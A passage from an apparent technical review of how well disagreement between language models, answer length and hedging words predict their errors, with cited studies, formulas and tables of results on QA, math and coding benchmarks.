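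The clearest support for the view comes from cases where models answered most consistently. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and selected the 5% of cases with the least within-model variation. Among these, the epistemic term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference shrank as within-model variation rose. Some earlier methods consult a second model only when the first one's answers vary, so they would miss errors that the first model makes consistently.

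The benefit for abstention was smaller. When each score was used to choose which 80% of questions to answer, total uncertainty raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 66.2% to 69.2% but lowered it on TruthfulQA from 75.0% to 73.0%. On the other tasks, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Two of the three largest gains are also based on very few errors. The researchers used only the first 100 prompts of each dataset, and each model made just three to seven errors on CoQA and three to nine in translation. An AUROC of 0.80 based on 5 wrong and 95 right answers has a standard error of 0.12 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The gain on HotpotQA is more reliable because each model made 29 to 42 errors there.

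### Why the epistemic term can do worse alone

On seven of the ten tasks, the epistemic term alone predicted errors less well than within-model variation did. This is partly because the epistemic term is designed to subtract within-model variation, which predicts many errors.

The subtraction can reverse the ranking. If similarity across models were the same for every question, the epistemic term would be highest where the reference model was most consistent, so it would rank answers in the opposite order to within-model variation. Llama's results on NQ-Open look somewhat like this, with an AUROC of 0.808 for within-model variation and 0.389 for the epistemic term.

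A strong model can also look uncertain because the comparison models are wrong. On XSum, Qwen was right 48% of the time and no other model was right more than 20%. Qwen's epistemic term had an AUROC of 0.31, so the term was usually higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Llama was the most accurate model on GSM8K, where total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.626, compared with 0.727 for within-model variation. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with less reliable models may explain such cases. Removing style differences would not fix this, because the models really do give different answers.

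### Why subtracting self-similarity leaves style in

The epistemic term doesn't fully correct for style. It compares similarity across models with similarity within one model, which removes only the variation among that model's own answers. A habit that appears in every answer lowers the model's similarity to other models but not the similarity among its own answers, so the subtraction doesn't remove the habit's effect.

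Suppose two models always give the same correct answer in different styles. Answers from the same model have a similarity of 0.95, because the wording varies slightly, and answers from different models have a similarity of 0.80. Total uncertainty is 0.20, and subtracting the within-model variation of 0.05 leaves an epistemic term of 0.15, all of it due to style.

The mathematics shows this more generally. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that cosine similarity is a dot product, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the average embeddings of the two models' answers. Ignoring the pairs that match an answer with itself, the epistemic term is

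$$\mu\cdot\mu - \mu\cdot\nu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert^2 \quad \text{if } \lVert\mu\rVert = \lVert\nu\rVert$$

Random changes in wording largely cancel out in the averages $\mu$ and $\nu$, but a model's consistent style remains. If the two models always give the same answer, the whole distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ comes from how they write and what they include besides the answer. Hamidieh and colleagues derive the left-hand side for a broader class of similarity functions in their appendix and interpret it as a distance from the ideal model. That distance is zero only if the average embeddings match in style as well as content.

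Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, make a related point about single models that answer questions about images. The average distance between answers is greater than zero if some have different embeddings, even when they all mean the same thing. They recommend grouping answers by meaning, then measuring distances only between groups. Applied to several models, this would remove the error when the models agree, provided the grouping ignored style. When the models disagree, the distance between groups would still include differences in wording.

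The disagreement score can still be useful as measured, because if style added the same amount to every question's score, the ranking of questions would not change. The case for using it fails only if the effect of style varies between questions enough to hide differences in content.

### Signs that the noise matters

The same experiments give some reason to think it does. The smallest gains, between 0.02 and 0.03, were on TruthfulQA, QASPER and GSM8K. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute these small gains to questions that have several valid answers or answers in different styles.

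GSM8K is the most informative of these because each problem has a single numerical answer. Correct responses can differ only in their working and wording, and the models wrote out their working in full. If the cross-model comparison measured only the answer, the small gain could not be due to problems having several valid answers. Style may explain the small gain, but so may differences in accuracy. Llama's AUROC fell by 0.10, perhaps because the other models were less accurate, and without Llama the average gain is 0.07.

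XSum fits the explanation less well. A text has many valid summaries, yet the average AUROC gain on XSum was 0.10. Much of that gain came from weaker models such as Mistral, whose AUROC rose from 0.482 to 0.725.

The epistemic term predicted errors better on datasets where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72) than on those where each model succeeded on different questions. The researchers conclude that it works best when models phrase a correct answer alike and make different mistakes. But this analysis compared which questions the models got right, not how they phrased the answers, so the part about phrasing is an inference.

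Changing the comparison rule gives more direct evidence. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the sentence encoder with a DeBERTa entailment model and used its entailment probability as the similarity. The AUROCs below are again averages over the five models.

| Comparison rule | Within-model variation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| Entailment model | 0.769 | 0.857 |

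They cite this result to show that the method works with either rule, but it also shows that the choice of rule matters more across models than within one. Within-model variation predicted errors about equally well with both rules, while the gain from adding other models rose from 0.04 with the sentence encoder to 0.09 with the entailment model. A sentence encoder that is sensitive to style would produce this pattern, because style varies more between models than within one. However, the test did not isolate style, and the entailment model may be better in other ways. In either case, the sentence encoder missed useful information about disagreement.

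### Choosing the comparison models

Hamidieh and colleagues wanted comparison models that were not near-copies of the reference model and that covered a range of plausible answers, with more weight for more credible models. They considered their five models similar enough in accuracy to weight equally. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the team tried many approaches that were more complex, but taking models from different companies worked best.

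One alternative used copies of the reference model with random noise added to their weights. These copies sometimes improved on within-model variation, but by less than models from other companies did. They probably write much like the original, so style should add less to their disagreement. But they also share most of its knowledge and mistakes, so their weaker results don't show whether style helps or harms the score.

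Adding comparison models raised the AUROC on almost all tasks, and the gain was usually largest when going from one comparison model to two. The comparison models didn't need to be as strong as the reference model. On TriviaQA, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error prediction even for the much larger Qwen2.5-32B.

Different companies' models still share many errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same statements to be true or false, so style could not affect the comparison. If two models accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false statement is

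$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Choosing models from different families lowers $\rho$, but the error rates also matter. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements and $\rho$ is 0.36. Both models then accept the same false statement 9.8% of the time. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping $\rho$ at 0.36 and lowering one model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 8.1%.

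Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities with probes, small classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and the share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, this share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Using models from different developers therefore gives limited protection against shared errors. The protection may be greater on open questions, because two wrong models can give different wrong answers, whereas two models that wrongly accept a statement necessarily agree.

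### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment with normalised answers or with models released in 2026. Such a study could score the same responses twice, in full and after extracting the answers, to measure how much style affects the result. The closest later work uses answers in a fixed form.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested models on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and counted only the chosen letter. To predict errors by Qwen2.5-7B, Ali checked whether two larger models from other families, Mistral-Small-22B and Gemma-2-9B, chose the same letter. This gave an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.653 for 100 samples from Qwen alone. Pairs of large models chosen the same way, from outside the tested model's family, also beat repeated sampling for three of the four other models,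 but not for Phi-3-mini.

Disagreement can therefore find errors when style doesn't affect the measurement, but how well it does so depends on which models are paired. The AUROC for Qwen, averaged over all 253 possible pairs, was only 0.671, not significantly better than the AUROC from sampling Qwen alone.

Even single-letter answers can reflect habit instead of knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" in 81% of its replies, which looked like knowledge whenever "A" was correct. Ali warns that such a preference could be counted as missing knowledge in scores like the one by Hamidieh and colleagues. The preference doesn't explain the result for Qwen, however, because the average AUROC was 0.788 when the other models answered with the options in a different order.

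The results of *CUSP* on newer commercial models and of Wei and colleagues on computer programs also support using disagreement. However, *CUSP* compared extracted options and Wei and colleagues compared program behaviour, rather than full text.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) has a second model read the first model's answer instead of generating its own. The score is the second model's perplexity, which is high when that model gives the answer's tokens low probability. On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. Results on TriviaQA were mixed. When Qwen2.5-7B checked answers that Llama-3-8B had based on a passage, the AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.885 for Llama's own perplexity. Unfamiliar wording raises this score just as an unfamiliar fact does, so style affects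 this method too.

Some confident errors would go undetected by any measure of disagreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller check with Claude models from versions 4.5 to 4.7, the two smaller models chose the same wrong options as GPT models more often than chance would predict. Comparing these models would miss the errors they share, whether or not the comparison removed differences in style.

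## The case that length and wording carry information about uncertainty

A fourth view is that style is partly evidence of uncertainty, rather than only noise to be removed or tolerated. A model that lacks an answer may write more than usual, add words such as "maybe", or list several possibilities. If so, reducing its response to a short span discards signs of uncertainty that could help predict errors.

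### Wordy answers to short questions

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, looked for this behaviour in 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose questions with reference answers of at most three words from five datasets, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

The study scored replies by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. Adding words to a reply can't lower its recall, yet verbose replies averaged 12 percentage points lower than concise ones and had lower recall in 63 of 70 combinations of model and dataset. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-4o's recall was 70% for concise replies and 44% for verbose ones. In another test, of four models, longer replies also scored higher on standard measures of uncertainty.

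Some of the verbose replies look like attempts to cover a gap in knowledge. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, one model replied "It is very large". When asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, another listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the answer was bunny costumes. Other replies were verbose only because they repeated the question or added formatting, which doesn't necessarily indicate doubt.

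### The length of reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and most of the recent evidence concerns the length of that text. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale et al., 2025) used this length as an uncertainty score for six reasoning models. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC averaged 0.728 over ten datasets and ranged from 0.616 to 0.810. The probability the model assigned to its own text did only slightly better, at 0.744.

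Length predicted errors better than chance even among mathematics problems of similar difficulty, so this result does not seem to arise only because hard questions need more steps and cause more errors. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty more strictly by comparing responses from the same model to the same problem. The researchers drew ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. Wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,910 tokens for one with 7 billion.

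Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes informative only after training in reasoning, but all their models derived from Qwen2.5. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen, Olmo and Gemma models and found length informative even without such training. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for non-reasoning models. Question format mattered more than reasoning training. Across models and benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi suggests that length varies too little on multiple-choice questions to be as informative.

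On some tasks, longer reasoning accompanies better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most models' answers were slightly better when their reasoning was longer. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its reasoning texts and 0.58 for the longest quarter. The correlations were below 0.2 and statistically significant for only two models, but their direction is the opposite of that found in mathematics. A system that treated length as a warning sign on this task would tend to reject the slightly better answers.

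Long reasoning also does not always express doubt. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at a relational reasoning task, holding the model, the problem and the length fixed. The share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong attempts. Length may therefore indicate an error because the model is repeating itself. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between changes in reasoning length and changes in a model's confidence.

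### Words that express doubt

Hedges seem to be a more direct sign of doubt than length. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" in reasoning by three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The models used these words more often on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, than on two easier sets. On the 2024 AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 75% more often than the 14-billion-parameter model, and "perhaps" 235% more often. These are total counts, and the smaller models also wrote longer solutions, so part of the increase comes from length.

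Length can account for much of the apparent link between hedges and errors. Devic and colleagues found that counting a single well-chosen word, usually "maybe", predicted errors about as well as length did. The AUROC for hedge counts in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 fell from 0.807 to 0.474 when Althoubi corrected for length. But on a set of visual puzzles, Wang found 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters in wrong attempts than in right ones, with the model, puzzle and length held fixed. Hedges therefore add information to length on some tasks but not on all.

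Checking whether a model's reasoning contains any hedges may be more useful than counting them. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In the quarter of responses whose reasoning contained no hedges, the answer was right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% overall.

For the rest, they divided the number of hedges by one plus the number of phrases that indicate checking, such as "let me check", so a hedge raises the score less if the model also checks its work. This ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for reasoning length and 0.741 for semantic entropy, which needed ten samples per question. Combining the ratio with the model's stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.790.

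In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that hesitant wording has an internal cause. They identified directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish words of doubt from words of certainty. Shifting the activity along these directions could make the model hesitate, even on simple questions. The wording can therefore result from the model's internal state, but that state need not match the difficulty of the question.

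### Hedging as a learned manner

A model can also learn to sound uncertain. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by four language models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other people. It distinguishes genuine markers, which tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without doing either. The models' essays contained 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, about twice as many as the experts' (0.057) or the other writers' (0.058). The difference in genuine markers was much smaller, and the experts used more of them than the models did (0.283 per sentence compared with 0.242).

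Bakhshi didn't measure whether the claims were true, so these figures don't show that hedges are useless for predicting errors. The prompt also told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, and a language model could apply the labels without a full check against human judgement. Bakhshi found no significant difference among the four models, but two of them contributed only 12 and 13 essays, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

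Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence that hedging is a habit. They trained several models on only 800 examples of reasoning, in which "wait" appeared an average of 77 times per response. The models picked up the habit and used "wait" more often than "perhaps", which was rarer in the examples. In a separate test, a language model judged whether reasoning had gone wrong at moments when four reasoning models questioned their work without having found an error. On average, it judged that the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24% of these cases. Such doubts could still be informative if errors were even less common at other moments.

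Expressing doubt can be useful to a model even if it is a learned habit. When Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B on reasoning without expressions of doubt, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 80% to 43%. Telling models to leave out such expressions to make their styles more alike could therefore make their answers worse.

Preference tuning can discourage hedging. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to correct answers that expressed doubt. A model trained on such scores might stop hedging without becoming more reliable. How often a model hedges therefore depends on its training text and the reward as well as on its uncertainty.

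### Changes within a model and steady differences between models

Whether style is informative depends mainly on what it is compared with. A model that usually answers in ten words may be in doubt when it writes thirty. But if a model always writes two hundred words, length can't be used to tell which of its answers are doubtful.

One can separate these effects by writing the logarithm of the length of model $m$'s response to question $q$ as

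$$\ell_{mq} = a_m + b_q + d_{mq}$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's usual length, $b_q$ is how much longer or shorter all the models write on this question, and $d_{mq}$ is whatever remains. The difference between two models on the same question is then

$$\ell_{1q} - \ell_{2q} = (a_1 - a_2) + (d_{1q} - d_{2q})$$

Comparing the two models' lengths cancels $b_q$, which may be the best sign that a question is hard, and leaves only the steady difference $a_1 - a_2$. Suppose the model that usually writes ten words writes 30 on a hard question, and the model that usually writes two hundred writes 600. Each response is three times its model's usual length, but the second is still twenty times as long as the first, so a comparison between the models doesn't show the increase.

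Evidence that length predicts errors doesn't justify leaving style in a measure of between-model disagreement. Such a measure can detect a change that affects only one model, through $d_{mq}$, but it mixes that change with the models' fixed habits and misses any change the models share.

Zhang and colleagues' figures show that a steady difference in verbosity between models can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave verbose replies 26% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 14%, yet Claude's average recall was higher, at about 60% compared with 49%. Within each model, however, verbose replies had lower recall on average, by 9 percentage points for Claude and 13 for Llama. A reader would therefore have done better than chance by trusting each model's briefer replies, but would usually have chosen the less accurate model by trusting the briefer one.

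Consistent differences in style between models are sometimes informative. The three DeepSeek models that Kim and colleagues compared all learned to reason from text written by the same larger model, so the smaller ones' extra hedges may well reflect lower ability. But the hedges only suggest which model is weaker overall, not which of its answers are wrong. For models from different companies, even inferring overall ability is unsafe, because their training text differs.

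Pandey and colleagues designed their score with these differences in mind. They built a separate list of hedges for each model from 90 of its reasoning texts, without needing to know which answers were right. They then standardised the score within each model and dataset, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above that model's average on that dataset.

The rule for responses without hedges is harder to transfer between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning had no hedges in 53% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's had none in only 0.9%, or seven responses, of which four were right. Part of this difference may arise because the companies show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary may leave out hedges.

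Althoubi's results also suggest that each model needs its own baseline. A score that combined six signals, including length and hedging, usually still ranked answers well when it was moved from one model family to another, but its estimates of the probability of being right were less reliable. On Olmo models, those estimates differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.097 when the score was fitted to Olmo and 0.343 when it was fitted to Gemma. A fixed threshold for abstention could therefore fail on a new model even if the ranking remained useful.

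### What a bare answer keeps and loses

Suppose three models are asked for the capital of Australia and each always gives one of the following responses.

| Response | Extracted answer | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | canberra | None |
| "Probably Canberra, though some say Sydney" | canberra | The hedge and the mention of Sydney |
| "I am not sure" | None | The refusal, if the program discards responses without an answer |

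If the comparison rule treats all three full responses as different, between-model disagreement is $\ln 3 = 1.099$, the maximum for three models. Extracting the answers puts the first two responses in the same class. If the refusal gets its own class, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and disagreement falls to 0.637. If the program discards the refusal, disagreement is zero, as if all three models had confidently answered Canberra.

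Comparing full responses can also lose the doubt. If all three models gave the second response, disagreement would be zero with or without extraction, because all three responses would express the same doubt in the same words. If one model used "probably" in every answer regardless of its uncertainty, a sensitive comparison rule would count that as disagreement on every question. To use hedges as evidence, a system has to record them directly instead of relying on how they affect the similarity between responses.

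One way to do this is to keep the answer, the hedge and the refusal in separate fields, as in the illustrative record below. None of these researchers proposes this format.

| Response | Answer | Hedge | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Canberra | None | No |
| "Probably Canberra, though some say Sydney" | Canberra | "Probably"; mentions Sydney | No |
| "I am not sure" | None | "Not sure" | Yes |

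A system could then calculate disagreement between models from the answer field alone and report the number of refusals beside it. Here two models give the same answer, though one of them hedges, and a third declines to answer.

The hedge field must be interpreted separately for each model. Suppose a model is wrong on 25% of questions, and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it hedges on 15 wrong ones and 15 right ones, so a hedge raises the probability of error from 25% to 50%. If another model with the same error rate hedges on 80% of both its right and wrong answers, a hedge leaves the probability at 25%. Estimating these rates requires a set of questions with known answers.

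Filling in the fields can also introduce mistakes, as answer extraction does. "Though some say Sydney" may express the model's own doubt or report a common misconception. Keeping the original words in the hedge field would let a person check which reading fits. A system could also record length as a multiple of the model's usual length, but it would need a separate baseline for each kind of task. In Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on four other benchmarks than on MATH-500.

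## How much disagreement remains when every answer has the same form

If style caused most of the measured disagreement between models, little should remain when every answer has the same form. Two kinds of task come close to testing this. In coding tasks, a computer can run two programs and compare their outputs, however different the code looks. Multiple-choice questions and labelling tasks reduce every answer to a letter or a label. *CUSP*'s results on multiple-choice questions suggest that style isn't the only source of useful disagreement.

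### Comparing programs by what they do

Wei and colleagues run every program on the same test inputs. If $f_y(t)$ is the output of program $y$ on input $t$, the record of the program's behaviour is

$$o(y) = [f_y(t_1), \dots, f_y(t_R)]$$

Two programs belong to the same cluster if their records are identical. They can differ in variable names, comments, layout and even algorithm, as long as they produce the same outputs. A language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote the test inputs for the main experiments. If two programs differ only on inputs that the tests don't include, the method wrongly puts them in the same cluster.

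One problem is to find the fewest steps needed to collect the numbers 1 to $k$ from the end of a list. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with different code but the same mistake, so its semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B's programs were also wrong but behaved differently from Qwen's, so combining the two models' programs gave a high uncertainty score.

The main experiments used LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems with hidden tests. Wei and colleagues drew 12 programs for each problem, either all from one model or six from each of two. They then correlated the entropy over clusters with the average share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A correlation nearer −1 means entropy predicts failure better. For pairs, the entropy includes both variation within each model and disagreement between the two.

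| Pair of models | First alone | Second alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-8B | −0.668 | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B and gpt-oss-120B | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |

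Wei and colleagues compare each pair with its first model, which makes the improvement for Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B look large. But GLM4-9B alone did almost as well as the pair. The clearest gain came from pairing gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which are from different companies. The two largest models together did slightly worse than gpt-oss-120B alone. The comparison is also imperfect because each correlation uses the programs that went into the score, so a pair's figure covers a different set of programs from either model's own figure.

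The benefit was larger for abstention. The system accepts a problem only if the entropy is below a threshold, and then returns a program from the largest cluster. Wei and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepted 5% of the problems on which the returned program failed. Its acceptance rate on problems where the program succeeded rose from 40% to 72% when GLM4-9B was added to Qwen3-8B. Adding a second model also raised the rate from 18% to 49% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 41% to 60% for gpt-oss-20B.

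When Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B were each used alone, accepting 10% of failures instead of 5% almost exactly doubled the share of successes accepted. This would happen if more than 10% of the failures had zero entropy, since no threshold could separate them from successes with zero entropy. Adding a second model probably helped because it disagreed with some of these repeated errors.

### Shared errors on multiple-choice questions

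Programs can fail in many ways, so two wrong programs will often behave differently. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, and models choose the same one more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this using answers from two public leaderboards. HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

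Disagreement between two models can't expose an error when both choose the same wrong option. Suppose one model is wrong on 20 questions, and a second model is right on 10 of them and wrong on the other 10. If they choose the same wrong option on six of those last 10, disagreement exposes 14 of the first model's 20 errors. If they chose at random among three wrong options, it would expose about 17.

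More accurate models shared more of their errors. According to the regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues on HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would agree on 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 160 questions, every model's answer differed from the key. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Most questions had a valid key, so faulty keys don't explain the general pattern. But as models make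 fewer real mistakes, faulty keys account for a larger share of apparent shared errors.

Shared errors harm majority votes more than they harm the detection of disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

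The majority vote was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. On the remaining 14.1%, at least one model was right, so the models disagreed on at least about 90% of the questions the vote got wrong. Whether this disagreement could be used in an uncertainty score depends on how often the models also disagreed when the majority was right.

### Labels that models use differently

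Labelling tasks also fix the form of an answer, but the correct label may be debatable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels that 13 models gave to texts with labels from human coders. If a share $p$ of the models applies a label to a text, its measure of disagreement is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The logarithms are to base 2, so the maximum entropy is 1. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the average was 0.178 for texts on which the coders agreed and 0.551 for texts on which they disagreed. In the studies with less reliable coding, the averages were 0.201 and 0.533. For comparison, one dissenting model out of 13 gives an entropy of 0.391, and two give 0.619.

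The models' disagreement was therefore informative, but it seems to have reflected difficult or ambiguous texts as much as any lack of knowledge. Changing the prompt also changed most models' labels more often on texts that the human coders disagreed about. This suggests that some of the disagreement between models came from texts on which each model's own label was unstable.

If a scale has middle labels, models' answering habits can again affect how much disagreement is measured. In May 2026, a fact-checking platform asked five AI systems to rate 1,000 claims from its users as true, mostly true, misleading or false. All five chose the same label for 33% of the claims. For another 33%, they differed only by neighbouring labels, such as "true" and "mostly true". For 21%, at least one system chose "true" and another chose "false".

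The models used the scale differently. Gemini 3 Pro chose "true" or "false" for 94% of the claims, compared with 55% for Claude Opus 4.7. Two models could therefore agree that a claim is accurate apart from a detail, for instance, and still label it differently. If one always called such claims "true" and the other "mostly true", their measured between-model disagreement on those claims would be at its maximum.

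A direct conflict between "true" and "false" is harder to explain this way. But only two of the five systems could search the web, which matters for claims about recent events. The platform also had no verified labels for the claims, so its comparison does not show which systems were wrong or whether disagreement predicted errors.

### Disagreement without tuned styles

Another way to avoid the effect of tuning is to compare models that have not been tuned. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, from November 2026, mainly compares families of base models, including Pythia, DataDecide and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In some of these ensembles, the members differ only in their random seed, which affects things like the starting weights. Every member gives probabilities for the next token of the same text, so differences in the length or layout of whole answers do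 not arise.

The researchers measure disagreement by how much combining the predictions reduces the loss, a measure of prediction error that is lower when the true next token gets a higher probability. Let $\bar L$ be the members' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Then

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E)$$

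The left side is the average member's avoidable loss, which the researchers interpret as epistemic uncertainty when the models are calibrated. The first term on the right is visible as disagreement. With their preferred form of averaging, it is zero when all members make the same prediction. Disagreement can't reveal the second term, which consists of the errors that the combined prediction still makes, including those that every member shares.

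Substantial disagreement remained without any tuning, and it fell slowly as models grew. According to the fitted curves for the public models, making the members ten times larger would reduce the visible part of the avoidable loss by 24–37% and the invisible part by 42–53%. The visible part would therefore make up a growing share of the avoidable loss, although the estimates of the invisible part depend on $E$, which nobody knows exactly.

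Among the larger public models, disagreement was also a better indicator of high avoidable loss than the entropy of a single model's prediction. The researchers estimated avoidable loss by comparing each model with a larger reference model. On specialised material such as chess games and chemical notation, disagreement could be several times higher than on ordinary text.

These results show that disagreement between models can be informative even when tuning hasn't given them different styles. Some of the disagreement between base models may still be about wording rather than facts, since two models can differ over whether "large" or "big" comes next while agreeing about everything the sentence asserts. The amount of disagreement over next tokens also can't be compared directly with the amount over complete answers.

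### Right answers that differ

Two answers can differ in substance without either being wrong. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) gives the example "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. It proposes having a judge decide whether each sampled answer is adequate and using the share of adequate answers as the confidence score, instead of measuring how much the answers vary. A model would then get a high score for giving three different but correct definitions and a low score for repeating the same nonsense. The method depends on the judge recognising an adequate answer.

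Some clearly worded questions also have several right answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prepared two sets of such questions, 468 from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, for which heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. To estimate how often each answer should occur, they counted how often the corresponding fact appears in English Wikipedia. This gave probabilities of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen.

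Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)$, the distance from the reference distribution $p^*$ to the predicted distribution $p$. Suppose each of three models always gives one of the three answers, and no two models give the same one. Their between-model disagreement is $\ln 3 = 1.099$, the maximum. But their average distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is only 0.004 away from $p^*$. By this definition, the ensemble has almost no epistemic uncertainty even though its models disagree as much as possible. Tomov and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of disagreement.

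They also tested an ensemble of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, and grouped answers with the same meaning. The table shows how well between-model disagreement ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, on the same scale as the AUROC.

| Versions of the three models | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Disagreement was a good guide to epistemic uncertainty on TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, but almost useless on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the tested scores, including those based on ensembles, tended to fall as epistemic uncertainty rose.

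However, epistemic uncertainty defined this way differs from error in the usual sense. A model that always answers "oxygen" is right every time, yet it is infinitely far from the reference distribution because it gives heat and fuel no probability. The results therefore show that disagreement does not track how closely models match Wikipedia's frequencies, but not how well it would identify wrong answers to the same questions. Tomov and colleagues found similar frequencies in two other large text collections, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach such frequencies with unlimited data.

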